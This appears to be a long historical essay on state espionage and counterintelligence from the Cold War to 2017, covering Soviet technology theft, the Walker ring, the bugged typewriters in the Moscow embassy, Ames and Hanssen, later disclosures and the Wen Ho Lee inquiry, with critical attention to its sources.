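The bloc also had insiders in defense firms, some for many years. Manfred Rotsch, the head of planning at the West German aircraft company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, spied for the KGB from 1967 to 1984. James Harper, an American engineer, gave Polish intelligence dozens of documents on missile defense between 1971 and 1981. He got the documents through his girlfriend, later his wife, so vetting him would not have protected them.

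About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified, and many came from conferences or public databases. The secret documents mattered more than their number suggests. Soviet evaluators rated only 5 to 10 percent of the filled requests as most significant to military research, and the intelligence services helped fill about 90 percent of those.

A separate program bought equipment in bulk for production lines. The Soviets relied on Western middlemen, who set up dummy firms, falsified export licenses and took a fee or commission. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. In late 1983 he tried to ship seven American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany, and Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment. The middlemen negotiated in Moscow and arranged everything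 else themselves, so few Soviet officers were exposed, and customs officers had a better chance of stopping the shipments than counterintelligence did.

### Whose savings figures these are

The savings in the 1985 report are the Soviet ministries' own estimates. Pentagon officials refused to say how they had obtained these estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. In the best-known case, Soviet designers used documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar to develop their own new fighter radars, and estimated that this saved five years and 35 million rubles.

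The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important. It still judged these estimates conservative, because they probably left out capital costs and counted each saving only in the year of the acquisition. American officials also had reasons to prefer a large number. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger used the report to argue that the West was subsidizing the Soviet military buildup. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, mailed copies to a Heritage Foundation director and a Senate aide. In the cover letters, released as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), he hinted that the CIA had written the report.

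The budget of half a billion rubles a year comes to 2.5 billion over five years, well above the 1.4 billion that the ministries claimed to have saved. The comparison is rough, because most requests went unfilled, so the collectors probably spent much less than the full fund, and because the savings cover only part of what they acquired. Still, it suggests that the Soviets were not mainly trying to save money on research.

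The Soviets seem to have wanted better weapons. Of the roughly 5,000 military projects that benefited each year, about 27 percent skipped or shortened a stage of research. In most of the others, designers used Western material to raise the technical level of what they were already building. The Pentagon also noted that the Soviets still took about as long to field advanced weapons. If so, designers used the time they saved to build more complicated weapons.

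### Farewell

Vladimir Vetrov was a KGB engineer who evaluated the material that Directorate T collected, so he saw what came in from every country. While he was serving in Paris, a Frenchman named Prévost, who worked with the French counterintelligence service, the DST, helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials (Oleson 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). Vetrov later volunteered to spy for the French, who called him Farewell.

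Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, photographed about 4,000 KGB documents and handed them over to French intelligence. They included the names of more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's technology collection arm, at ten stations in the West. They also included more than 100 leads to Line X recruits and reports on what the Soviet collection program had acquired and still wanted. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981.

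Directorate T had been operating for eleven years by then. Weiss and a few colleagues had suspected an organized campaign since the early 1970s, but intelligence officials turned them away for lack of evidence, and there was no evidence because nobody had asked the agencies to collect it. Vetrov's documents are also the most likely source for the 1985 report's detailed description of the Soviet system.

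According to Weiss, Vetrov killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park in early 1982 and stabbed a woman, who survived. The investigation exposed his spying, and the Soviets executed him, in 1983 by Weiss's account.

The CIA then briefed NATO governments. Weiss credits the briefings with the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and in 1983 alone 25 countries expelled 141 Soviets. Weiss probably overstates the damage in writing that Soviet technology collection crumbled and never recovered. Some GRU officers escaped exposure, and the East European services and the middlemen were still working. In 1985 the Pentagon expected the collectors to fill more than 5,000 requests in the five-year plan then ending, up from 3,500 in the previous one. However, that forecast may rest largely on data from before the expulsions, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

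### Doctored goods

The CIA also learned from Vetrov's documents what the Soviets still wanted to steal. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the CIA's director, that the United States supply some of it in a form that would pass inspection but fail later. He argued that the plan would work even if a double agent revealed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. Lavrenty Beria had been similarly suspicious of the atomic intelligence in the 1940s.

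Weiss reports that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He cites *Aviation Week and Space Technology* for the program's existence, but the evidence for its results is mostly his own account, and having proposed the program gave him a motive to see it as a success. He also claims that the Soviets never detected the operation, which an American official could not easily know.

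The most dramatic story, that CIA computer sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia, is also the most doubtful. It comes from a column by William Safire, a former White House colleague of Weiss's, which the Taipei Times (2004) reprinted. Weiss's own article, published eight years earlier, mentions the turbines but no explosion. He might have kept quiet about a classified success, but he disclosed other details freely, and an unconfirmed story from a friend two decades later is weak evidence.

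His remark that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design is doubtful for a different reason. He heard it from NASA's administrator, but the Pentagon thought that unclassified NASA documents had saved the Soviets years of work on their shuttle. The shuttle made a successful unmanned flight in 1988, so if the Americans did plant a bad design, it did not stop the shuttle from flying.

### Copying IBM

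IBM introduced its System/360 family of mainframe computers in 1964 and the improved 370 in 1970. The Soviet Union and its allies copied the architecture of both for a series they called Ryad. Ryad computers could therefore run software written for IBM machines, which saved the bloc much of the work of writing its own.

Copying also tied the bloc to IBM's schedule. A copier can't begin in earnest until the original exists, and then has to obtain and understand the manuals, make the parts and get a factory to produce the machine reliably. Meanwhile, the original maker is working on the next model. By the time the first Ryad computers appeared, in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the 370. When the commission requested the 370 documents, it specified material no older than 1974 and also asked for information on IBM's future projects, so the Soviets understood the problem. Switching to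 a design of their own was hard too, since it would have meant giving up the borrowed software.

The Soviets also copied Western chips. One Soviet microprocessor was a modified Intel 8080A, and its makers worked Intel's part number into their own. The Pentagon thought the Soviets were good at basic research but bad at getting advanced devices into mass production, which requires a good deal of tacit knowledge. Western manufacturing equipment gave them some of that knowledge because it was built into the machines. The Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment in about a decade, and the Pentagon believed this was largely why the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985.

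Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, was more pessimistic in his 1994 memoir. As Weiss reports, he put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years and said the country had no domestically made supercomputer. The two estimates cover somewhat different things, and each suited its author, since the Pentagon wanted tighter controls and Sagdeev was a critic of the Soviet system. But the Pentagon also expected the gap to widen again. Copying a chip meant tracing its connections and working out how it had been made, and newer chips had hundreds of thousands of connections.

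### Measuring the return: the Stasi files

None of this shows how the bloc would have done without theft. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that scholars have struggled to demonstrate much effect and that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. East Germany is the best test case because a database of what its spies delivered survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

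Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used that database to estimate what East Germany gained. The database covers the information that foreign informants of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, sent back between 1970 and 1989. Each entry has a date, the informant's code name and a list of keywords, which they used to match the information to industries. The estimates draw on 151,627 items and 16 sectors, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). The informants were often mid-ranking engineers in West German firms. The Stasi department that ran the collection had only about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988.

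The study compares sectors by total factor productivity, the output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. If stolen information helped, sectors that received more of it should have gained more on their West German counterparts in the following years. The comparison also accounts for each sector's own research and how far behind it started.

The Stasi may have aimed its spies at sectors that the government already favored, in which case those sectors would have gained anyway. Glitz and Meyersson addressed this in two ways. First, they used only information from informants already in place at the start of the period, whom the Stasi cannot have recruited in response to later events. Second, they looked at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting, for reasons that probably had little to do with the sector's prospects. In their working paper, both methods gave somewhat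 larger effects than the simple comparison. They also found that Stasi information did not predict changes in the productivity gap between West Germany and other Western countries, where it should have had no effect.

In the published version, an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany in a sector by 7.3 percentage points. Without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Equivalently, the American Economic Association says that spying kept productivity about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and it puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

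The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) found that the average productivity gap, 189 percent in 1989, would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, and they called the overall effect modest. The productivity figures are also reconstructed from internal East German statistics, because a planned economy has no market prices for measuring output. The early informants may also have been in sectors that the government kept favoring for twenty years, and the first method would not rule this out.

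Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, which they measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued from the Stasi files that the whole program failed because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and money went into stealing technology instead of creating it. Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage harmed research but consider the program a success overall. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since a stolen process can raise output within a few years, while the harm from neglecting research may build over decades, and the data stop in 1989.

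### What a lagging state gets from theft

East Germany gained most in the sectors that were already close to the West German level, where engineers could understand what they received and had factories able to use it. Computers and electronics was the most targeted sector, but it remained far behind West Germany. Its productivity gap was 416 percent in 1989 and would have been 562 percent without espionage, according to the working paper.

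Most of the return came from relatively few high-quality items, which fits the Soviet evaluators' view that only a small share of filled requests mattered greatly. A thief who collects 100,000 documents a year may therefore lose much of the benefit if the victim protects a few hundred of them well, though neither side may know beforehand which ones.

A single theft is worth less than a steady supply to a state that has let its own research decline. A stolen chip design loses its value as its owner develops newer ones, and the state then needs the next design even more than it needed the last. Western controls could therefore be useful even when they only delayed a theft. The embargo also made theft more valuable, because the bloc had few legal ways to get the same technology. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* cites this as one reason to be cautious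 about applying the East German result elsewhere.

The effect of losing the supply of stolen technology is harder to establish. Weiss thought the loss of Line X, just as Reagan's defense buildup began, helped make the Soviet Union unable to compete. He hoped only that Farewell might get a footnote when historians explained the end of the Cold War. But the Soviet economy was already in trouble, and oil prices fell in 1986, cutting export earnings.

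## Insiders and cipher secrets in the military and intelligence services, 1967 to 2017

The American armed forces and intelligence agencies had more money for guarding secrets than IBM and Messerschmitt, stricter rules and a staff with clearances. Guarding secrets was also close to the center of their job, while for the two companies it was a sideline. The Soviet Union still read much of the US Navy's traffic for about seventeen years, and in the mid-1980s it had a source in the CIA and another in the FBI at the same time.

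### The Walker ring

In late 1967 John Walker, a Navy communications specialist in debt, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell cipher keys.

The Navy enciphered its messages with machines such as the KL-7, which several allied countries also used. The KL-7 passed each letter through a row of rotors, wired wheels that swapped one letter for another, and most of them turned as the operator typed. Everyone on a network had the same machine, but the key changed each day. The key told operators which rotors to use and how to set them, and a custodian kept the printed list of keys in a safe. A thief who had a machine but no list could not try all the possible settings, because there were far too many. The designers of such machines assume that an enemy will capture one sooner or later, as North Korea did in January 1968 when it seized the intelligence ship Pueblo.

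This design put nearly all of the secrecy into the lists, and Walker was a custodian of them in Norfolk. He sold secrets over 18 years for about $1 million, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). The Navy also rewired the rotors from time to time. Rijmenants (2014) reports that the KGB gave Walker a device for reading the new wiring, and that the FBI later found the device in his house. Walker also supplied technical drawings and repair manuals. Soviet analysts could then decipher messages just as an American radio room did. According to Crypto Museum, Walker sold the key lists of other machines too, so new machines did not solve the problem.

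The Navy sent orders to its ships over a continuous broadcast, which they received without replying so as not to reveal their positions. The ships on a broadcast needed the same daily key, so a key list copied in one place exposed the traffic to all of them. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier) includes the abstract of a thesis by the Army officer Laura Heath, who asked why the system had been defenseless against one sailor. She blamed cursory personnel investigations, the large number of people with access to keys, and audits that could not have detected copying even in theory. Auditors check that every list is in the safe, which doesn't show whether someone has photographed one.

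Custodians did not always use the protections they had. In the spring of 1984, a chemist from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes American ciphers, visited the USS Mount Whitney. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, the custodian there praised the plastic bags that the key canister came in as excellent for storing fish bait. He had taken all the keys out of the tamper-proof canister at once, which defeated its purpose.

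Walker kept selling secrets after he retired from the Navy by recruiting a friend, his brother and his son. His ex-wife, Barbara, had known about the spying for years, and in late 1984 she told the FBI. Agents followed Walker to a drop site in Maryland and arrested him on May 20, 1985. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports Walker's view that he might have gone on spying if not for her. His Soviet handlers had warned him that she was the weak link.

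According to Maneki, the ring reportedly helped the Soviets decipher more than a million naval messages. That figure probably comes from Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in August 1985 and returned to Moscow three months later, so it needs the same caution as any defector's numbers. The messages would have been most valuable in a war, when the Soviets could have used them to find American ships and submarines. No war came, so nobody learned how much damage the loss would have done in one.

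Peace also made the theft harder to notice, because the US Navy in the 1970s was not losing ships, which would have given it a reason to suspect its codes. During the Second World War, the British deduced that the Germans were reading their naval messages and brought in a better cipher, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Even losing ships does not always make a navy suspicious enough. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* explains that when the German admiral Karl Dönitz worried about the Enigma machine, the service responsible for the ciphers investigated, and it wanted to believe that they were safe.

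### The typewriters in the Moscow embassy

A cipher protects a message only after someone has enciphered it. In the 1970s the Soviets began to collect American documents before that, while secretaries were typing them.

In August 1983 the NSA learned that an ally had found an advanced Soviet bug in its embassy. The agency reasoned that the KGB would hardly spend so much on an ally and ignore the United States, so it planned Project GUNMAN, which would take every piece of electronic office equipment out of the American embassy in Moscow and examine it at home. The NSA told almost no one. Maneki writes that its director expected the CIA to mishandle the plan and did not want to bring it to the State Department, whose security the NSA had been criticizing for years. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984, and the embassy's staff heard only that they were getting an equipment upgrade.

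About ten tons of new equipment went to Moscow that spring, in crates with microscopic marks on the staples. The Soviets turned off the embassy's elevator for maintenance after the first day, so the Americans carried most of the equipment by hand. The embassy needed 250 IBM Selectric typewriters, but the NSA could find only 50 and put them in the most sensitive offices.

About 25 people then searched the old equipment in laboratories and trailers at the NSA's headquarters. They began with the cipher machines, where they expected to find a bug. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a typewriter. He x-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar that ran along its length. He won a $5,000 bonus and said he had been lucky. Sixteen typewriters turned out to be bugged, thirteen from the embassy and three from the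 consulate in Leningrad.

The bug exploited the way a Selectric prints. The letters are on a ball, and metal arms tilt and turn the ball to the right one, with a different combination of movements for each character. The Soviets had replaced six arms with ones that had a small magnet at the tip. Sensors in the bar detected which arms moved, and the electronics reduced each combination to four bits, stored eight characters and sent them by radio to a listening post in one very short burst. Four bits have only sixteen values, so different characters must have shared a value, and the listeners had to work out the text from probabilities. They could not detect spaces or hyphens.

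The first bugged typewriter was shipped in October 1976, nearly eight years before the Americans found the bugs. Inspectors came close in 1978, when they discovered an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician examined typewriters that year but x-rayed only the motor and the parts around the power supply. Maneki says he found nothing because the bugs then ran on batteries. But her own chronology shows that a typewriter with a mains-powered bug went to Moscow in November 1977, so he may have looked at the wrong machines. The inspectors' equipment, some of it from the 1950s, missed the bugs' short signals. The Soviets also hid the signals among television broadcasts and could switch the bugs off by remote control. Another clue was that the Soviets forbade their own staff to type classified documents on electric typewriters.

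The damage assessment failed because the FBI could not establish which offices had used the sixteen machines. The State Department destroyed its inventory records every two years. As a result, nobody knows whether the Soviets read cables to Washington or only routine office paperwork. The investigators found no sign of an American accomplice. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters. A skilled technician would have needed about half an hour for each.

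After the story reached the press in 1985, the State Department created a bureau for diplomatic security, and in 1988 it built a facility to inspect and pack the office machines it sent abroad. Congress provided $35 million in 1986 to improve embassy security, but the agencies did not cooperate enough to carry out all the recommendations. The embassy's new office building, begun in 1979, cost far more, and the Soviets had put so many bugs in it that the government refused to use it. As one would expect of an NSA publication, this history makes the NSA look very good and the State Department look bad, but responsibility for the failures of 1978 extended to the government's technical inspectors more widely.

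### Ames and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked against Soviet intelligence, volunteered to the KGB in April 1985. In June he gave it the names of many of the Soviet officials secretly working for the United States. Within about a year the CIA and FBI lost nearly every important source they had in the Soviet government. Ames went on spying until the FBI arrested him on February 21, 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu* reported that his spying led to the deaths of ten or more sources and compromised over 100 operations.

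The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes at length the warnings that the CIA missed. Ames drank heavily and was careless with documents. He bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a salary of under $70,000, and explained the money by saying that his Colombian wife's family was rich. A colleague reported his new wealth in November 1989, but the CIA took years to examine his finances properly. He also passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. A joint CIA and FBI team, formed in 1991 to explain the losses, found compelling evidence against him, but its report of March 1993 listed him only as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations.

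Besides removing these sources, the KGB fed the CIA reports through agents it controlled. In October 1995 the CIA's director, John Deutch, told Congress that the agency had passed some of these reports to policymakers without warning them, although its officers knew or suspected that the sources were under Soviet control. This kind of damage can outlast the spy's arrest, because analysts have to go back over years of reports and decide which to believe.

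In 1994 Congress passed a law that required agencies to tell the FBI immediately if they suspected that a foreign power had obtained classified information. The law also gave investigators access to the financial records of people with clearances. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Oversight over Intelligence Activities* (1995) calls it the most significant counterintelligence legislation Congress had ever passed, though the committee was describing its own bill.

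The FBI, whose agents had caught Ames, also employed a Russian spy, Robert Hanssen. He joined the bureau in 1976 and spied from 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991 and 1999 to 2001. The main public account is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), a 31-page summary of a 674-page classified report. Hanssen gave Moscow thousands of pages on American plans for nuclear war, weapons technology and the identities of sources. He received at least $570,000 in cash, plus three diamonds.

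His colleagues had many chances to catch him, or at least to take away his access:

- In 1981 his wife found him with a message from Soviet military intelligence. She did not report him, and he confessed to a priest.
- In the late 1980s colleagues saw him reveal secrets to a Soviet defector. They tried informally to keep sensitive material from him, but nobody recorded the breach.
- In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser. The supervisor dismissed it.
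- In 1993 he approached a Russian officer in a garage and said that he was an FBI agent who had spied for the KGB. Russia, suspecting a provocation, protested to Washington. Hanssen followed the FBI's investigation of the incident on its own computers.
- Later, technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software on his office computer. He said he wanted to connect a color printer.

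The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or asked him for a financial disclosure, and it reinvestigated his background once in 25 years. He deposited some of the KGB's money in an account under his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He repeatedly searched the bureau's computer system for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The system could record such searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless there was already an allegation.

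In the late 1990s the FBI was looking for a spy it believed was more damaging than Ames. It settled on a CIA officer, investigated him at length and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a proven KGB mole. He was innocent. The investigators had never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee, and they identified their colleague Hanssen in late 2000 only after getting outside information, reportedly a KGB file they bought from a former Russian officer for $7 million.

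The Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen was no master spy and that the lack of deterrence played a major part in his decisions. Hanssen told interviewers that if he had expected a high risk of detection, "I would never have done it", and he thought financial disclosure would have deterred him most. His account is plausible for 1979 and 1985 but fits less well with 1993, when he took enormous risks for no clear gain. A caught spy may also prefer an explanation that puts part of the blame on his employer.

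After Ames's arrest, FBI security managers proposed random polygraph tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, mainly because they feared false positives. After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI adopted the tests, along with a financial disclosure program and a separate Security Division. But more than two years later, its computer system still had the weaknesses Hanssen had exploited. The FBI did not want to pay for changes to a system it planned to replace, and in 2005 it abandoned the replacement. The new controls may have prevented other betrayals since then, but there would be no evidence of people who were deterred from spying.

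The damage is hard to divide between Ames and Hanssen. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs called Hanssen's treason possibly the worst intelligence disaster in American history, and the Senate committee had already described the Ames case in similar terms. Ames named Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers secretly working for the FBI, in June 1985, and Hanssen named them again that October. The Soviets executed both officers, and catching only one of the spies would probably not have saved them.

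### Disclosures, stolen tools and stolen files, 2013 to 2017

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, copied classified files and gave some of them to journalists. In a review, the House intelligence committee put the total he copied at about 1.5 million documents, most of which he may never have read or passed on. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The source, former CIA programmer Joshua Schulte, received a 40-year prison sentence in 2024.

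Both were disclosures to the public, not thefts by a state. They are included with Walker and Hanssen only because an insider has to get around the same access rules, searches and audits whether the copy is for a newspaper or an embassy.

The CIA's internal task force on the WikiLeaks disclosures reported in October 2017 that those controls had been very weak. Most of the sensitive hacking tools were not in separate compartments, users shared administrators' passwords, and nothing effective stopped people from copying data to removable drives. The task force could only estimate that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes had been taken. The theft happened in the spring of 2016, and the agency learned of it when WikiLeaks published the material about a year later. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not know. Earlier cases had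 also come to light through outside sources, with an ally's warning exposing the typewriters, an ex-wife exposing Walker and a Russian file exposing Hanssen.

The Shadow Brokers, who began to post NSA hacking tools online in August 2016, are harder to classify because nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. Many analysts suspect Russia. In April 2017 they released EternalBlue, which breaks into computers running Windows. North Korean hackers used it the next month in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and demanded payment, and Russian military hackers used it in June in the destructive NotPetya attack. The tools were working copies, but the NSA could still reduce their value. Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the release, apparently after a warning from the NSA, and the attacks did most of their damage on computers whose owners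 had not installed it.

In another theft, intruders took information that the security regime itself had created. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, kept the files from most background investigations. In 2015 it announced the theft of records on 21.5 million people, including the forms on which applicants for clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use. The intruders had been in its network since at least May 2014, copied the investigation files that summer and went undetected until April 2015. They also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect.

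In this case, the detection lag of less than a year mattered little, because the files cannot be changed like a cipher key. A list of people with clearances, together with their debts and foreign relatives, may for decades help a foreign service choose whom to approach. Assessments of vetting should count this risk as a drawback, because a government that investigates millions of people has to store what it learns about them.

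### What the protection cost

In April 1994, two months after Ames's arrest, the government first reported what it spent on protecting classified information, at the urging of a congressman. The CIA said its costs were classified. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) ridiculed this because the figures were only rough estimates.

The Information Security Oversight Office then published a total almost every year. It reached $16.89 billion for fiscal 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), and $18.39 billion for fiscal 2017, the last year in the series. The office's *2017 Report to the President* adds $1.49 billion spent by private contractors. The main parts of the government's share were as follows.

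| Category, fiscal 2017 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Protecting classified computer systems | $6.59 billion |
| Security management, oversight and planning | $5.45 billion |
| Physical security | $2.63 billion |
| Personnel security, including clearances | $2.14 billion |
| Training and awareness | $836 million |
| Operations security and the search for bugs | $238 million |

Spending on management and planning grew by 28 percent in one year and accounted for about four-fifths of the total increase over 2016. This looks more like a change in what agencies counted than a sudden increase in planning, but outsiders could not check. The category that included searches for devices like the Moscow bugs came to little more than 1 percent of the total.

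The office did not trust these numbers. Agencies struggled to separate the cost of protecting secrets from the cost of protecting everything else, since a guard at a gate does both, and the office could not audit or reconstruct what they submitted. In September 2018 its director, Mark Bradley, told agencies not to send in their cost forms for that year. *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (Bradley, 2018) described this as the first step in a reform lasting several years. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) noted that the next annual report had 12 pages, down from 69. Bradley announced in the Information Security Oversight Office's *2019 Report to the President* that he had ended the old data collections and was preparing a new questionnaire, which he expected to include costs. The partial figures agencies have given since,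 such as those for clearance investigations, do not add up to a comparable total.

PERSEREC, the Defense Department research center that produced Herbig's study, has kept a list of known American spies since the 1980s. It counted 150 people up to 2001 and 173 up to 2007, and Herbig's study later counted 209. Dividing the 2017 bill by 209 gives about $88 million per spy, but that figure doesn't measure the return on the money.

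The list starts in 1947, but the cost series starts in the 1990s. More seriously, the list leaves out undetected spies, so better counterintelligence could make it longer. It also leaves out the people whom vetting turned away or the fear of arrest deterred, although most of the money was meant to stop people in these ways.

The list also gives every case equal weight. Ames and Hanssen count as two of the 209, the same as two sailors whom the FBI caught in a sting before they had passed anything. The sixteen typewriters and the files taken from the Office of Personnel Management count as zero because no American was involved.

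## Alleged Chinese espionage at US nuclear laboratories, 1995 to 2004

In 1995 weapons experts concluded that China held classified information about the W88, the newest warhead in the US nuclear arsenal. The government has never publicly shown who supplied it. Investigators came to focus on Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. The alarm led Congress to reorganize the nuclear weapons program and order lie-detector tests for thousands of its workers.

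### Small warheads and a Chinese document

China tested a series of smaller thermonuclear warheads between 1992 and 1996, then announced that it would stop testing. Lighter warheads fit on missiles that trucks or submarines can carry, and these missiles are more likely to survive an attack. In the late 1990s China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States and was developing a mobile one, the DF-31, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair for Congress. The most advanced small warhead in the American arsenal was the W88, which submarines carry on the Trident II missile.

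Analysts doubted that China had made this progress alone, partly because it seemed to have obtained secrets from the weapons laboratories before. In 1990 the press reported that China had stolen data on the neutron bomb from the Livermore laboratory around 1980. The FBI investigated a scientist there, who lost his job, but it had too little evidence to charge him. Peter Lee, a physicist, admitted in 1997 that during a trip in 1985 he had told Chinese nuclear scientists about his classified laser work at Los Alamos.

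In 1995 a walk-in, someone who approaches an intelligence service uninvited, gave the CIA a secret Chinese document dated 1988. It contained design information on the American W88 warhead and technical information on five other American warheads. If China had this material by 1988, the United States took at least seven years to detect the loss, and did so only because someone handed it the evidence.

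The source was also suspect. In July 1996 the CIA sent a warning about the document to the agencies that had received it. The House committee that later investigated the affair disclosed that Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in. Nobody has established why China would reveal its own success. The committee suggested that China might have wanted to make the walk-in credible as an agent, make its arsenal look more formidable or set off a disruptive spy hunt.

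In 1999 and 2000, a team led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows reviewed the government's handling of the case. *The Bellows Report* (Department of Justice, 2000) remains the best account of the investigation, although censors removed many passages. A planted document can still contain real secrets, and none of the weapons experts the team interviewed thought the CIA's warning invalidated their finding of a leak.

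### How the inquiry settled on one man

In the summer of 1995 the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, assembled a panel of warhead designers and intelligence analysts to study the evidence. After four meetings, the panel wrote a two-page report. It found that China had obtained a limited amount of classified information, which had shown its designers what was achievable and helped them avoid dead ends. The panel also thought that China might have made its advances on its own.

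The FBI never received those two pages. The Energy Department's intelligence office briefed the FBI in October 1995 with no weapons designer present, and described a larger and more definite loss than the panel had found. As a result, according to the Department of Justice review, the FBI "investigated the wrong crime" from May 1996 until early 1999.

The mistake changed the list of suspects. The W88 was already in service, so the limited information the panel meant had gone to the Navy, contractors and many Energy Department offices. The larger loss pointed to Los Alamos. Compartmentalization would have made the source easier to find by shortening the list of people with access. An FBI supervisor who arrived in Albuquerque in 1998 called the Energy Department's report on its inquiry "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

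That report began as a broad search with one investigator and an FBI agent on loan. The investigator warned in April 1996 that it was too early to draw conclusions. Within weeks he and his colleagues turned the draft into a case against Wen Ho Lee and his wife, Sylvia, whom they called "the most logical suspects". The final version left out the FBI agent's plan for further work and, without explanation, dropped another preliminary suspect. The Energy Department delivered it on May 28, and the FBI opened a full investigation of the Lees two days later.

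Investigators had reasons to suspect Lee. He had worked at Los Alamos for about two decades, mostly on programs that simulate nuclear weapon detonations. In 1982 he had telephoned the Livermore scientist under investigation over the neutron bomb, and in the 1980s he had twice visited China and met nuclear scientists there. His wife had often hosted Chinese delegations. The Bellows team thought Lee was a proper suspect but should not have been the only one.

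The FBI then treated the supposed theft of a warhead design as a minor matter. For much of the investigation, the case was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence program, and the office gave other work to both agents headquarters sent to help. The FBI could have searched Lee's computer files at any time from 1996, but it received poor legal advice and did not try. In 1997 the Justice Department refused to seek a warrant for electronic surveillance. The Bellows team thought the FBI's request, as written, met the legal standard, but the request repeated the Energy Department's mistake about what China had obtained, so no court should have received it.

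Meanwhile, Lee kept his access to classified information because the FBI did not want to alert him. In August 1997 Louis Freeh, the bureau's director, told the Energy Department that this was no longer a reason to let him keep his access, but the department did nothing until December 1998. Lee could still enter a vault with 50,000 classified documents, and nobody was monitoring him. If he had been a spy, the investigation would have given him more than two extra years to steal secrets.

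### What the Cox Report claimed

The House committee, led by the Republican Christopher Cox, first investigated Chinese launches of American satellites and widened its inquiry to the laboratories in October 1998. Its members approved the report unanimously, and a declassified version of 871 pages came out on May 25, 1999.

The committee said China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. It said the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own" and had let it move in a few years from 1950s weapons to modern ones. The walk-in's document covered six warheads, the same number as on the committee's list without the neutron bomb. Much of the committee's main claim therefore seems to rest on a single document, delivered by someone working for China.

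The intelligence agencies had already published the main findings of their own damage assessment in April (reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*). They agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this information "probably accelerated" its development of future weapons. They did not know whether China had blueprints or other documents, and they also attributed its progress to published material and its own work. After a briefing for Congress, a senior official told reporters, "We can't determine how much they got," and could not say how important the stolen information had been (Los Angeles Times, 1999).

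Two other groups thought the committee had exaggerated. In June 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, sided with the intelligence agencies. It rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that it had nearly duplicated the W88. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) went further in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University. Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who wrote its chapter on nuclear weapons, called the allegations of theft largely unsupported. He argued that even if China fielded new warheads, nobody could separate the benefit of stolen information from that of public knowledge and Chinese research.

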